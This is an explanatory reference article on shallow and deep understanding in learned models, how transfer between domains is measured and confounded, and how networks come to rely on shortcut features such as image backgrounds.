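# Shallow and deep understanding in learned models, and how to measure transfer

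## What does it mean for a learned system to understand something shallowly or deeply?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), philosophy and cognitive science use the terms shallow and deep understanding to grade how well a system grasps its subject. A learned system gets its abilities from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Roughly, it understands something shallowly when it gets right answers by relying on cues that merely accompany them, and deeply when it relies on whatever makes those answers right.

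A system with shallow understanding can score as well on a test as one with deep understanding. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a doctor who must decide whether to trust an AI model's diagnosis of an unusual patient. Even if the model scores 95% on a diagnostic benchmark (a standard set of test questions), it could be relying on shortcuts. The doctor could check how the model did on similar cases, but which cases count as similar depends on what is causing the illness, which is what she was asking the model.

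Her worry is about transfer, which is the effect of training in one setting (the source domain) on performance or speed of learning in another (the target domain). What transfer to expect depends on why the system succeeds. It may have picked up surface cues, found structure that several domains share, or modeled the process that produces its data. These three explanations are a way to organize the evidence, not an established taxonomy, and other work divides understanding differently. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, for instance, divide it into a grasp of concepts, of facts and of principles. A system may also succeed for different reasons on different tasks.

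### Training, testing and looking inside

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a machine-learning system as a function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into an output. The parameters $\theta$ are numbers that the training procedure adjusts until the outputs for a set of examples, the training data, are close to the desired ones. Developers hold back other examples as test data. Good results on the test data suggest that the system has learned some regularity (generalisation) rather than only storing individual training examples (memorisation).

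A neural network computes its function in layers. For example, a network that decides whether a picture of 28 by 28 pixels shows a cat takes in 784 numbers, one per pixel. Each layer multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer outputs the probability that the picture shows a cat. The layers between the input and the last layer are called hidden layers, and the pattern of activity an input produces in them is the network's representation of that input.

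Test data usually come from the same statistical source as the training data and are then called in-distribution. Data from a different source are called out-of-distribution. A model that succeeds on one kind can fail on the other, even when the task is trivial. Freeborn describes an experiment in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network to copy its input, $f(x) = x$, using a few even numbers. The network copied nearby even numbers correctly but gave nonsense for odd ones.

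Marcus's data did not rule that outcome out. Countless functions agree on the even numbers and disagree on the odd ones, and the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as any basis for preferring one generalisation to another, apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) illustrates this with a learner that is told the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and asked for another valid string. The example is consistent with both "3,4 -> 5", the answer from a learner that prefers rules about the number line, and "3,4 -> 3", the answer from one that prefers strings sharing characters with the example.

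Some of a network's bias comes from its architecture, the way its parts connect, and some from earlier training. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) tested 430 models from four families of architecture and found that suitable earlier training reduced the differences between architectures and sometimes removed them. This influence of earlier training makes fine-tuning interesting. Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model, usually on a small new dataset. A small dataset leaves much of the model's behavior undetermined, so the result also depends on what the model learned before, which can help or hurt.

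A test score reveals little about a network's representations, so researchers examine them with a probe, a simple predictor trained to read a chosen quantity from the network's activity. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a probe that reads, from a network trained on the board game Othello, whether a black tile lies on square e4. The probe must be simple because a powerful enough predictor might compute the answer itself. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, include the same restriction to simple functions in their formal definition of a world model, an internal representation of the state of the system that produced the data. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may never use it, so *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025)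 recommends probing only as a source of hypotheses. Researchers can then test these hypotheses by intervention, changing the network's internal activity and checking whether its output changes as expected.

### The look-up table and the equation

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, imagine two systems that predict how far an object has fallen after a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of observed falls: so many metres after 1 second, so many after 2. EQUATION computes the distance from Newtonian physics,

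$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2,$$

where $d$ is the distance, $t$ the time and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s² on Earth. On a certain test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%. The percentages are invented, but there is a sound reason for their order: the formula leaves out air friction, while observed falls include its effect.

Two scientists can agree on all these facts and still disagree about which system understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark thinks performance is at least part of understanding, and so chooses LOOK-UP. Dr Decode thinks a score is only indirect evidence of understanding, and chooses EQUATION because its internal structure captures something about the process that generated the data, which the table leaves implicit at best.

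Chen and colleagues call positions like Dr Decode's model-based, meaning that understanding depends on the representations, algorithms or other properties inside a system. They call Dr Benchmark's position ability-based, meaning that understanding depends on what the system can do, whatever produces the behaviour. Someone with an ability-based view can still prefer EQUATION to the LOOK-UP table, without looking inside either, by counting performance on new cases. For example, LOOK-UP has no entry for 2.5 seconds, so it fails on that time, while EQUATION succeeds. Much AI evaluation works this way. Developers write adversarial or counterfactual test questions, and they often treat a failure to generalise as a failure to understand.

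Both accounts have known problems. A model-based account has to specify which internal properties count and how to detect them reliably. It also has to deal with properties that don't affect performance. Most people would hesitate to say that someone who constantly misapplied Newton's law of gravitation understood it, even if a scan showed that the person's brain encoded the law. An ability-based account has to justify inferring a general ability from a finite record of performance. If EQUATION accurately predicts how objects fall in a vacuum, it is unclear whether it understands falling objects in general or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum. A system that its developers have tuned to a benchmark may also do well on it but worse when the data shift slightly.

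On ability-based views, deeper understanding is better or broader performance, including out-of-distribution performance. This makes "Deep understanding leads to wide transfer" true by definition, so no experiment could support or refute it. The claim is empirical only if researchers can establish depth separately, from a system's internals or at least from behaviour other than the transfer they want to explain. That is why the three accounts are model-based. Each is a hypothesis about what a system has inside, and transfer is evidence for or against it.

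Chen and colleagues also discuss two requirements that some philosophers add: that a system's model or ability have the right causal history, and that the system have subjective experience. These may well matter to whether "understanding" is the right word, but they matter less for transfer, since two systems with identical internals will give identical answers in a new domain whatever their histories.

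### From the Earth to the Moon

Chen and colleagues consider their two systems only on Earth. This reference adds the case of the Moon, where $g$ is 1.62 m/s², and the other systems.

Without friction, LOOK-UP's entries for 1, 2 and 3 seconds are about 4.9, 19.6 and 44.1 metres, while the lunar distances are 0.81, 3.24 and 7.29 metres. Each entry is about six times too large. Nothing in the table connects the entries, so correcting one doesn't correct the others, and the distance for each time has to be measured again.

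Freeborn has a way of making this poverty exact. Let $L(D)$ be the number of bits it takes to list the data outright, $L(H)$ the number it takes to state a hypothesis, and $L(D \mid H)$ the number it takes to fill in the rest of the data once the hypothesis is given. The hypothesis offers genuine compression only if

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D).$$

A table grows with every fall it records, so it saves nothing. The formula stays the same length however many falls it covers.

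But pure memorisation is the extreme case, and most shallow systems do compress their training data. Suppose the laboratory that supplied the records always gave its heaviest balls the longest falls. A system could then use a short rule to predict distance from weight and pass any test from the same laboratory. Weight would be a surface feature, a property of the input that correlates with the right answer in the source domain but does not determine it. The rule would be a heuristic, because it gives right answers on some inputs without computing what determines them. Freeborn makes the general point in a footnote on shortcut learning, where a system compresses its training data using features, such as the background of a photograph, that do not reflect the deeper structure of the subject. The surface account covers both systems that memorise and systems that use shortcuts.

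A system that encodes only that distance grows with the square of time, $d = kt^2$, can fit the number $k$ from a single drop on the Moon. If the object falls 0.81 metres in 1 second, then $k$ is 0.81, and the system correctly predicts a fall of 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 metres in 2 seconds. A straight line from zero would fit the same measurement but predict 1.62 metres. The square law, learned on Earth, works on the Moon as an inductive bias that excludes the straight line. On the shared-structure account, knowledge transfers because the system has found a pattern of relations that holds in two or more domains whose surface features differ.

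EQUATION needs no examples of drops on the Moon if it represents gravity as a separate quantity. Given the new value of $g$, it computes the distance for any time. Performance in a target domain before any training on examples from it is called zero-shot transfer. The third account explains this transfer by a generative model, here meaning an internal model of the process that produces the data. A full model would represent the falling object's state (the facts that suffice to determine what it can do next) and how gravity changes that state from moment to moment.

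The proviso about $g$ matters because a system could instead store the single number 4.9 and multiply it by $t^2$. On Earth, its answers would match those of a system that computes ½ × 9.8 × $t^2$ at every time, so no amount of test data from Earth could distinguish the two. On the Moon, where $g$ is 1.62, their answers would differ because the first system has no separate value for $g$ to replace. It is equivalent to the square-law system, and would need to observe a drop on the Moon before it could predict correctly there.

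A system with a generative model also needs a value for $g$. If it can only get that value by dropping an object, it must calculate $g = 2 \times 0.81 / 1^2 = 1.62$ from a fall of 0.81 metres in 1 second, which takes exactly as many observations as the square-law system uses. The generative model has an advantage when $g$ can be measured another way, such as with a spring balance, or when the question changes. If it also represents how gravity drives a pendulum, the system can use $g$ from the falling object to predict that a one-metre pendulum, which swings there and back in about 2.0 seconds on Earth, will take about 4.9 seconds on the Moon. The square-law system can't make this prediction because its rule covers only falling objects.

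The three systems have counterparts in the history of astronomy, which Freeborn uses to argue that understanding comes in degrees. Tycho Brahe had accurate positions for Mars and could predict new ones by interpolation. Johannes Kepler derived positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton showed that elliptical orbits follow from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Chen and colleagues cite a related criterion, rooted in the philosopher Philip Kitcher's work, under which a model with Newton's laws is deeper than one with only Kepler's, because Kepler's laws can be derived from Newton's.

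*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that the three accounts form a ranking with the generative model at the top. It borrows a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter in which a computer built of falling dominoes tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, a certain domino never falls. A model that tracks every domino can predict this and trace it back from neighbour to neighbour, but tracking dominoes can't yield the explanation a person would want, which is that 641 is prime. One could add "641 is prime" to the model as another state, but Gupta and Pruthi reply that a framework that allows such states explains less and is harder to falsify.

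Their argument is about human-level understanding, but the example also applies to transfer. Someone who sees that the domino machine tests for primes can predict what an electronic circuit for the same job will do, while a perfect simulator of dominoes cannot. So knowledge of the abstract structure may transfer further than an accurate model of the mechanism when the new domain shares that structure but has a different mechanism.

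### What each account predicts

If a system relies on surface features, its accuracy in a target domain should stay high where those features still correlate with the right answer, even if much else has changed, and drop where the correlation breaks, even if the task is otherwise the same. Learning the new domain should take about as much data as training from scratch. There may even be negative transfer, where the system does worse than one trained only in the target domain because the old features still lead it to wrong answers.

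A system with shared structure should need few examples in the target domain. The number of examples it saves should depend on whether the relation holds there, not on whether the two domains look alike. It should also fail in a recognisable way when the relation doesn't hold. For example, an object falling through thick air soon reaches a steady speed, after which distance grows in proportion to time. The square-law system, fitted to one early measurement, would then overestimate the distance, and the error would grow with the length of the fall.

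A generative model should allow correct predictions with no examples from the target domain, once the changed quantities are known. It should also allow us to answer new kinds of question about the process, such as what would happen under an untried intervention. Its errors should come from what it omits, as EQUATION's errors come from omitting air friction. This prediction is the most demanding of the three and the easiest to refute, though a refutation may show only that the model is incomplete.

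### "Shallow" and "deep" in the study of language

Research on language uses the same two words in a different sense. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) apply them to the human brain. They define shallow understanding as building a representation of a sentence solely from knowledge of how people use language, and deep understanding as building rich mental models of the people, objects, places and situations the sentence describes. They propose that the brain's core language system is capable only of shallow understanding, and that deep understanding requires it to export information to other regions, such as those used to reason about other minds or physical objects. Part of their evidence is that the language system responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical nonsense, as to a plausible sentence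 about walking a dog. Their clearest example of an artificial system with shallow understanding is GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

Their "deep" is fairly close to the generative-model account, since a mental model of a situation goes beyond the words to what they describe. Their "shallow" differs from that of the three accounts. The representations they call shallow are abstract and stay much the same across paraphrases and even across languages, whereas a system that depended on surface features in the three accounts' sense might fail as soon as someone reworded the question. A system could be shallow by their definition and still transfer what it had learned from English to Finnish through structure the two languages share.

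Casto and colleagues caution that strong evidence for export exists for very few brain systems. The clearest case is the system for reasoning about other people's beliefs. They also note that activity outside the language system may be necessary but not sufficient for deep understanding, and that researchers have not yet agreed on a behavioural test of how deeply a person has understood a sentence.

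## How is transfer measured, and what can a transfer score hide?

The three accounts differ on how well a system should do in a target domain before it trains there, and on how fast it should improve once training starts. No single number captures both, so researchers use several measures of transfer, and two of them can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders.

### Four measures

Zero-shot accuracy is the easiest measure of transfer to obtain, since it takes only a trained system and test questions from the target domain. But it doesn't show what the system could do after a small adjustment. A network that sorts photographs into everyday categories has no output for "pneumonia", so it can't diagnose a single chest X-ray, even if its representations of edges and textures would help it learn to.

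Accuracy after a fixed number of target examples allows for such an adjustment. Measuring it requires labelled training data from the target domain and a choice of how many examples to allow, which can greatly affect the result. In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied ten models of EEG recordings (the brain's electrical activity, measured at the scalp) that had already been pretrained, meaning trained in the source domain. They fine-tuned each one on target tasks and compared it with a model of the same design that started from random parameters. The pretrained models were ahead by an average of only 0.4 points with 2% of the target data, the smallest amount tested, but by 8.2 points with all of it.

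Researchers can also fix the accuracy and count the examples a system needs to reach it. They have to choose the accuracy threshold and train the system many times on datasets of different sizes. The result is a number of examples, which is useful to anyone who has to pay for data. However, the count is undefined for a system that never reaches the threshold.

The remaining measure compares frozen probing, in which researchers train only a probe and keep the pretrained parameters fixed, with full fine-tuning, in which every parameter can change. The frozen probe comes closer to measuring what the representation already contains, but it doesn't measure how easily the network can adapt. *Transfer Learning Across Fast- and Full-Simulation Domains in High-Energy Physics* (2026) reports on networks that moved from quick, approximate simulations of particle collisions to detailed ones. Freezing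 only the early layers sometimes helped when target data were scarce, but it generally limited performance on the detailed simulations. In the EEG study, when pretraining data increased from 600 to 30,000 hours, fine-tuning changed the parameters less but the final representation more. The better-trained networks were easier to reorganise, which a frozen probe can't show. Full fine-tuning can instead hide what a network had already learned, because with enough target data the network may reach high accuracy whatever it started with.

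### Why each measure needs a baseline

A raw score on the target domain combines what a system learned earlier with what the target examples would have taught any learner. A score of 70% after 100 target examples is evidence of transfer if a system with no earlier training scores 20% after the same examples, but not if that system also scores 70%. To separate the two contributions, researchers train a system of the same design on the same target data from scratch, starting with random parameters. They make the same kind of comparison in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) defines three measures relative to a learner without transfer: jumpstart (the initial gain on the target task), time to threshold, and asymptotic performance (the level at which learning settles).

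The baseline for zero-shot accuracy is roughly chance, because a system with random parameters and no examples can only guess. A probe on a frozen pretrained network should instead be compared with a probe on an untrained network, which can score well above chance. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen made pictures of a large letter built from small copies of another letter and showed them to an untrained image network. Probes could identify the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, where chance was 4.3%. A probe that scores 60% on a pretrained network may therefore show nothing about the pretraining.

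Baseline scores can also vary widely between runs. *CENTILE* (2026) describes a model that estimates how long computing jobs will run, scored by the delays in the resulting schedule, so lower is better. With six hours of target data, three models trained from scratch from different random starting points scored from 36.7 to 124.5. The same pretrained model could have looked moderately or enormously better, depending on which run served as the baseline. With seven days of data, pretrained and from-scratch models performed equally well.

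None of these measures counts the source training. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* distinguishes weak transfer, which leaves out source training because it is already done, from strong transfer, which includes it. Most results for large pretrained models measure weak transfer. That's reasonable when the model already exists, but "needs less data" then usually means less *target* data.

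### A case where the measures disagree

Suppose a system trained from scratch needs 10,000 target examples to reach 80% accuracy, and two pretrained systems do as follows.

| System | Zero-shot accuracy | Examples needed for 80% | Examples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| B | 30% | 500 | 9,500 |

A scores higher on zero-shot transfer, and B scores higher on data saved. Their learning curves must cross, because A is ahead at the start and B is ahead at 500 examples. Accuracy after a fixed number of examples will therefore favour A if that number falls before the crossing and B if it falls after. A is the better choice for someone with no target data, and B is better for someone who can collect 500 examples.

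It is harder to say whether A or B understands more. B looks like the square-law system, which needed data from only one drop on the Moon. A's 55% could come from surface features that still hold in part of the target domain, and reliance on those features could explain why it learns more slowly later. But the numbers also fit less impressive explanations of B's result. For example, B may already have been able to do the task and used its 500 examples to learn the answer format.

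Such reversals happen in practice. In *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models pretrained on text to forecast series of numbers. They tried three ways of converting the numbers into tokens, the units a language model reads. With two of these, the pretrained models started with larger errors than models with random parameters. After a million tokens of numerical data, the pretrained models had smaller errors in every case.

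### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, gave "examples saved" a precise form. They pretrained language models on English text, fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python, and measured the loss, a measure of error in predicting the next token. Suppose a model reaches some loss after fine-tuning on $D_F$ characters of Python, and a model of the same size trained only on Python needs $D_E$ characters to match it. The effective data transferred is the difference,

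$$D_T = D_E - D_F.$$

For system B above, with accuracy in place of loss, $D_E$ is 10,000, $D_F$ is 500 and $D_T$ is 9,500. Pretraining has multiplied system B's data by 20 and system A's by 2.5.

Across models and datasets that each spanned several orders of magnitude, Hernandez and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted well:

$$D_T = k \, D_F^{\alpha} \, N^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. For transfer from English to Python, $k$ was 19,000, $\alpha$ was 0.18 and $\beta$ was 0.38. Tenfold more Python therefore raised the transferred data only about 1.5-fold, so the multiplier shrank as fine-tuning data grew. A model with ten times as many parameters transferred about 2.4 times as much. When half the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, $\alpha$ fell to 0.096 and $\beta$ stayed at 0.38. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that $\alpha$ measures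 how close the source is to the target, with a smaller value meaning closer, and that $\beta$ depends on the architecture and the target.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, "Scaling Laws for Transfer" reports a multiplier of about 1,000, read from its measured curves. Its formula gives a little under 500, so the fit to any single case can be loose. The paper fitted the formula only where data were scarce, meaning at most a tenth of what a model would need to get within about 1% of its best performance. The formula also can't describe zero-shot transfer, because it makes the effective data transferred, $D_T$, zero whenever the amount of fine-tuning data, $D_F$, is zero. To estimate that case, the paper had to treat the model as if it had been fine-tuned on one character.

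The exponents are now mainly of historical interest. They describe one pair of domains and one type of network, and later work has changed both the formula and the conclusions.

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, added the amount of pretraining, which the 2021 formula leaves out. He took a language model with 2.8 billion parameters at 15 stages of its pretraining and fine-tuned it on five datasets. Following earlier work on images, he fitted the loss as

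$$L(p,f) = \left(A\,p^{-\alpha} + G\right) f^{-\beta} + E,$$

where $p$ is the number of pretraining steps, $f$ the amount of fine-tuning data and $E$ the loss that no amount of data can remove. (These $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are not those of the 2021 formula.) $G$ is the transfer gap, the part of the problem that would remain for fine-tuning after unlimited pretraining. It was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for an encyclopedia of an invented universe. For images, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) likewise found that the amount of pretraining data had the largest effect on target performance, ahead of model size and the amount of fine-tuning data.

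In a model that learns many languages at once, each language is a source for the others. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, therefore gave each source its own weight. Apart from a correction for repeated text, their effective data for a target language $t$ is

$$D_{\text{eff}} = D_t + \sum_i \tau_i D_i + \tau_{\text{other}} D_{\text{other}},$$

where $\tau_i$ says how much of a target-language token one token of language $i$ is worth. On mixtures of languages held back from the fitting, separate weights for the main source languages raised the share of variance the formula explained from 0.66 to 0.82.

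Two findings make it doubtful that transfer is always equivalent to a fixed amount of data. In the forecasting experiments, models trained from scratch stopped improving while the pretrained ones continued to get better, so Riachi and colleagues concluded that no amount of extra data would close the gap. If so, $D_T$ has no finite value. *LightPFP* (2025) reports a milder case in models of the energies and forces between atoms, where the from-scratch model was levelling off and it was hard to estimate how much data it would need to catch up. However, the forecasting baseline may be unreliable, because its larger versions did worse than its smaller ones, which suggests a problem with training as well as a lack of data.

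The other finding is that a transfer score depends on the fine-tuning recipe as well as the model. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, held the target data at 4 million tokens and varied how they trained on it. Mixing general web text back in during fine-tuning helped as much as having up to 1.87 times as much target data. Running pretraining and fine-tuning as one continuous process, without resetting the training algorithm in between, helped as much as having between 2.77 and 9.92 times as much, depending on the target. If one model in a comparison gets a better recipe, the difference in scores may reflect the recipes rather than the models.

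### Negative transfer

Whether transfer is negative can depend on how much a system has trained in the target domain. Flan-T5, one of the forecasting models, is a language model with extra training in following instructions. It did worse than a randomly initialised model for the first 6 million tokens and better after that. Hernandez and colleagues saw the reverse in their smallest models, which had a million parameters. English pretraining helped these models when Python was scarce, but with more than 100 million characters of Python, models trained from scratch did better. They called this ossification because pretraining seemed to leave the weights in a state from which small models could not recover. They said that better tuning might have fixed it and that large models might behave differently. At a much larger scale, Longpre and colleagues found that fine-tuning a multilingual model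 on one language beat training from scratch at first but fell behind after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

Ossification can cause negative transfer even in a network that has learned nothing false, so negative transfer alone is weak evidence that a network has learned misleading surface features.

### What remains when the image is scrambled

Positive transfer has a similar ambiguity. People usually explain it by feature reuse, in which a network that has learned to detect edges, textures and shapes in photographs applies the same detectors to new images. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested this explanation by disrupting those features in the new images. They used a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and target sets that included photographs, clip art and quick line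 drawings. They cut each target image into square blocks, ranging in size from the whole image (224 pixels wide) down to single pixels, and shuffled the blocks at random. Shuffling single pixels removes every edge and shape but keeps the same pixel values. If feature reuse were the whole benefit of pretraining, the benefit should disappear on these fully shuffled images.

When images were cut into blocks and scrambled, the accuracy advantage of pretrained networks over networks trained from scratch shrank on photographs and clip art as the blocks got smaller. It did not shrink on line drawings, which look least like photographs. The pretrained networks learned their scrambled training images at a fairly steady rate whatever the block size, while the networks trained from scratch slowed down drastically. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that feature reuse matters a great deal but that some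 of the benefit, especially in speed, comes from low-level statistics of the data, such as the distribution of pixel values.

A further experiment supports the separation. When they fine-tuned networks saved at different points in pretraining, the gain in speed levelled off around the tenth checkpoint, but the gain in accuracy on photographs and clip art continued to grow until the sixtieth. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) found that with more target data, networks adapted more of their early layers and reused less.

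The explanation based on "low-level statistics" is an inference from what shuffling leaves intact. Pretrained weights also have properties that aren't knowledge of any data, such as a convenient overall scale, and earlier work on medical images, which Neyshabur and colleagues cite, had noted the role of these properties. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but under either one, a network can gain from pretraining without learning anything about the objects in the pictures.

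Hernandez and colleagues trained each model on a dataset of fixed size until it stopped improving, so their $D_T$ is an amount of data. Riachi and colleagues instead counted the tokens a model had processed by a given point in training. By that count, a model that only trains faster will also appear to need less data.

### Confounds that a baseline may not remove

Contamination is the presence of target data in the source training. A from-scratch baseline doesn't expose it, because the baseline isn't trained on the leaked data. Hernandez and colleagues worried that their English text contained stray Python. Zero-shot, their larger models did about as well on Python as if they had trained on an amount of it equal to 0.3% of the text. So they added that much Python to the pretraining data. If the text had already contained an equal amount, the effective Python data should have doubled. It grew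 4.5-fold, and they concluded that most of the effect was real transfer from English. Their test rules out a leak of 0.3% but not a smaller one. A leak of about 0.09% would fit both measurements if training on English made each character of Python as useful as 3.5 characters would be without it. Most of the benefit would then still come from English, but only because it helped the models learn more from Python that was already in the text.

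Other researchers deal with contamination when they choose their data. Chen, Peng and colleagues dropped every result where a model's pretraining data overlapped with the target dataset. Barnett used two datasets published after the pretraining data, one synthetic dataset, and the emails of the energy company Enron, which he knew were in the pretraining data. The transfer gap was 0.60 for the emails and 0.17 for the mathematics papers, which were almost certainly new to the model. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to whether a model was trained on the data.

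Even a new target can be closer to the source than it looks. Python files contain English in comments and function names, so some of the transfer from English to Python may be from English to English. A shared script can have a similar effect between human languages. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained on equal parts of two languages with models trained on the target language alone. Their score is zero when both models need the same amount of target-language text to reach the same loss, and negative when the two-language model needs more. It averaged −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Script mattered more than language family, which they attributed to shared fragments of words. *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (2025) found that the overlap in short word sequences between source and target predicted how well representations transferred.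 An experimenter should therefore remove overlapping text before attributing transfer to shared structure, for instance by deleting the comments from the Python files and renaming the functions.

An easy target also inflates a transfer score. Accuracy of 95% in the new domain may mean only that the questions there are simpler. The from-scratch baseline helps here, but differences between targets can still mislead. Barnett expected a large transfer gap for the genome of a house cat, which contains no language, but measured only 0.55. He attributed this to the genome having little learnable structure, since its irreducible loss $E$ was 2.68, the highest of the five. A small gap can therefore mean either that training on the source helped the model a lot with the target or that the target has little structure to learn.

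Finally, the missing structure may come from outside the system. Suppose someone asks a language model how far an object falls on the Moon in 3 seconds, and puts the formula and the lunar value of $g$ in the prompt or lets the model run a physics simulator. A correct answer then shows that the model can apply a formula or use a tool, but not that anything it learned about falling on Earth carried over. Training from scratch isn't a useful baseline here, because a network with random parameters can't use a prompt. A better control is to leave the formula out, or replace it with a false one in which distance grows in proportion to time. If the model's answers follow the false formula, its original success came from the prompt.

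## How can a system succeed on surface features alone, and how is that detected?

A false formula in a prompt works as a control because the two possible sources of an answer then give different results. Most tests for reliance on surface features work the same way. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call this reliance shortcut learning and attribute many of deep learning's failures to it. They note similar problems in education and animal psychology, so it may not be unique to machines.

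### A cue that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a network has to sort photographs of birds into water birds and land birds, with equal numbers of each. The background (water or land) matches the label in 95% of the training photographs. The bird's body is what makes it a water bird or a land bird, but it gives the right answer in only 90% of the photographs because some birds are blurred or half hidden. The developers then use the network somewhere new, where the background matches the label only half the time. The scores below assume that the two cues go wrong independently.

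| Photographs | Background rule | Body rule |
|---|---|---|
| Source domain, all | 95% | 90% |
| Source domain, where the cues disagree (14% of photographs) | 68% | 32% |
| Target domain, all | 50% | 90% |
| Target domain, where the cues disagree (50% of photographs) | 10% | 90% |

A developer who picks the rule with the better test score will pick the background rule. In the source domain, an ideal statistician who can see both cues will also follow the background whenever they disagree, because the odds that the background is right are 19 to 1, against 9 to 1 for the body. The statistician's yes-or-no answers are therefore identical to those of someone who never looked at the bird. A larger test set from the same source would only confirm the 95% accuracy.

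To find out which cue a network uses, researchers need to test it on photographs in which the cues disagree and record which cue each answer matches.

### Why training favours the easier feature

In the bird example, the network learns the surface rule because it is more accurate. Networks can also learn a surface rule that is less accurate than the alternative if it is easier to extract.

Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on strings of 32 ones and zeros that contained two cues to the correct label. The easy cue, in the first half of the string, could be computed with a simple weighted sum. The hard cue, in the second half, required XOR (exclusive or), which depends on whether bits differ, so no single bit is informative. They kept the hard cue matching the label 90% of the time and varied how often the easy cue matched it. To measure how much a network relied on each cue, they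 tested it on strings in which the other cue was random. Networks preferred the easy cue even when it matched the label only 80% of the time.

They also made pictures in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. Networks mainly learned colour when the choice was colour or shape, and shape when it was shape or texture. A probe on an untrained network also read colour most accurately, then shape, then texture. Training sometimes made the less favoured feature harder to read than it had been before. Training in the source domain can therefore hurt transfer by weakening a feature that the target domain needs.

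Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes. In one dataset, a feature that needed one piece predicted the class correctly for 95% of examples, and several features that needed six pieces did so for all of them. The networks scored about 95%. When Shah and colleagues randomised the simple feature, accuracy dropped to 50%, which is chance. Networks trained on data without the simple feature reached 100%, so they were able to learn the harder ones.

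Their best-known dataset joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks scored 100% on it, and randomly replacing the vehicles did not change their answers, although one of the networks could reach 95.4% on the vehicles alone. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) disputes that networks ignore the vehicle so completely. Using a spectral analysis that treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features, it finds that networks generally do learn features of the vehicle. The two results may be compatible, since a network may represent the vehicle without using it to classify the image.

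A feature can be easier to learn for reasons other than a simple boundary. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They made pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. A standard image network relied too heavily on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less reliable. This may be why backgrounds have such a strong effect, since they usually cover more of a photograph than the object does. In simpler data, linear models showed little bias towards more available features, but one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and greater depth made it worse.

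LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove how a shortcut can crowd out the right answer. Each input in their setting is a list of $d$ numbers, all either $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on the first two,

$$y = -x_1 x_2,$$

so it is $+1$ when they differ. The third number, $x_3$, equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of cases, and the rest are noise. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is any use alone, while $x_3$ is useful from the first step. Training adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, so the weights on $x_3$ grow exponentially. Soon the network gets nearly all examples right by a wide margin. Little error remains to drive further learning, and the combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$ stays suppressed.

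As $d$ grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on inputs where $x_3$ agrees with the label and 0% on inputs where it doesn't. This happens even with enough data to learn the XOR rule if $x_3$ weren't there. The proof requires $\lambda$ to shrink towards zero as $d$ grows, so it covers only shortcuts with very few exceptions. For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the XOR rule but still keeps the shortcut.

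### When more data helps

Simplicity bias is usually an advantage. Theodosis points out in *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it* that a network that fitted its training data with a random function would never generalise. Whether the bias helps or hurts depends partly on the amount of data.

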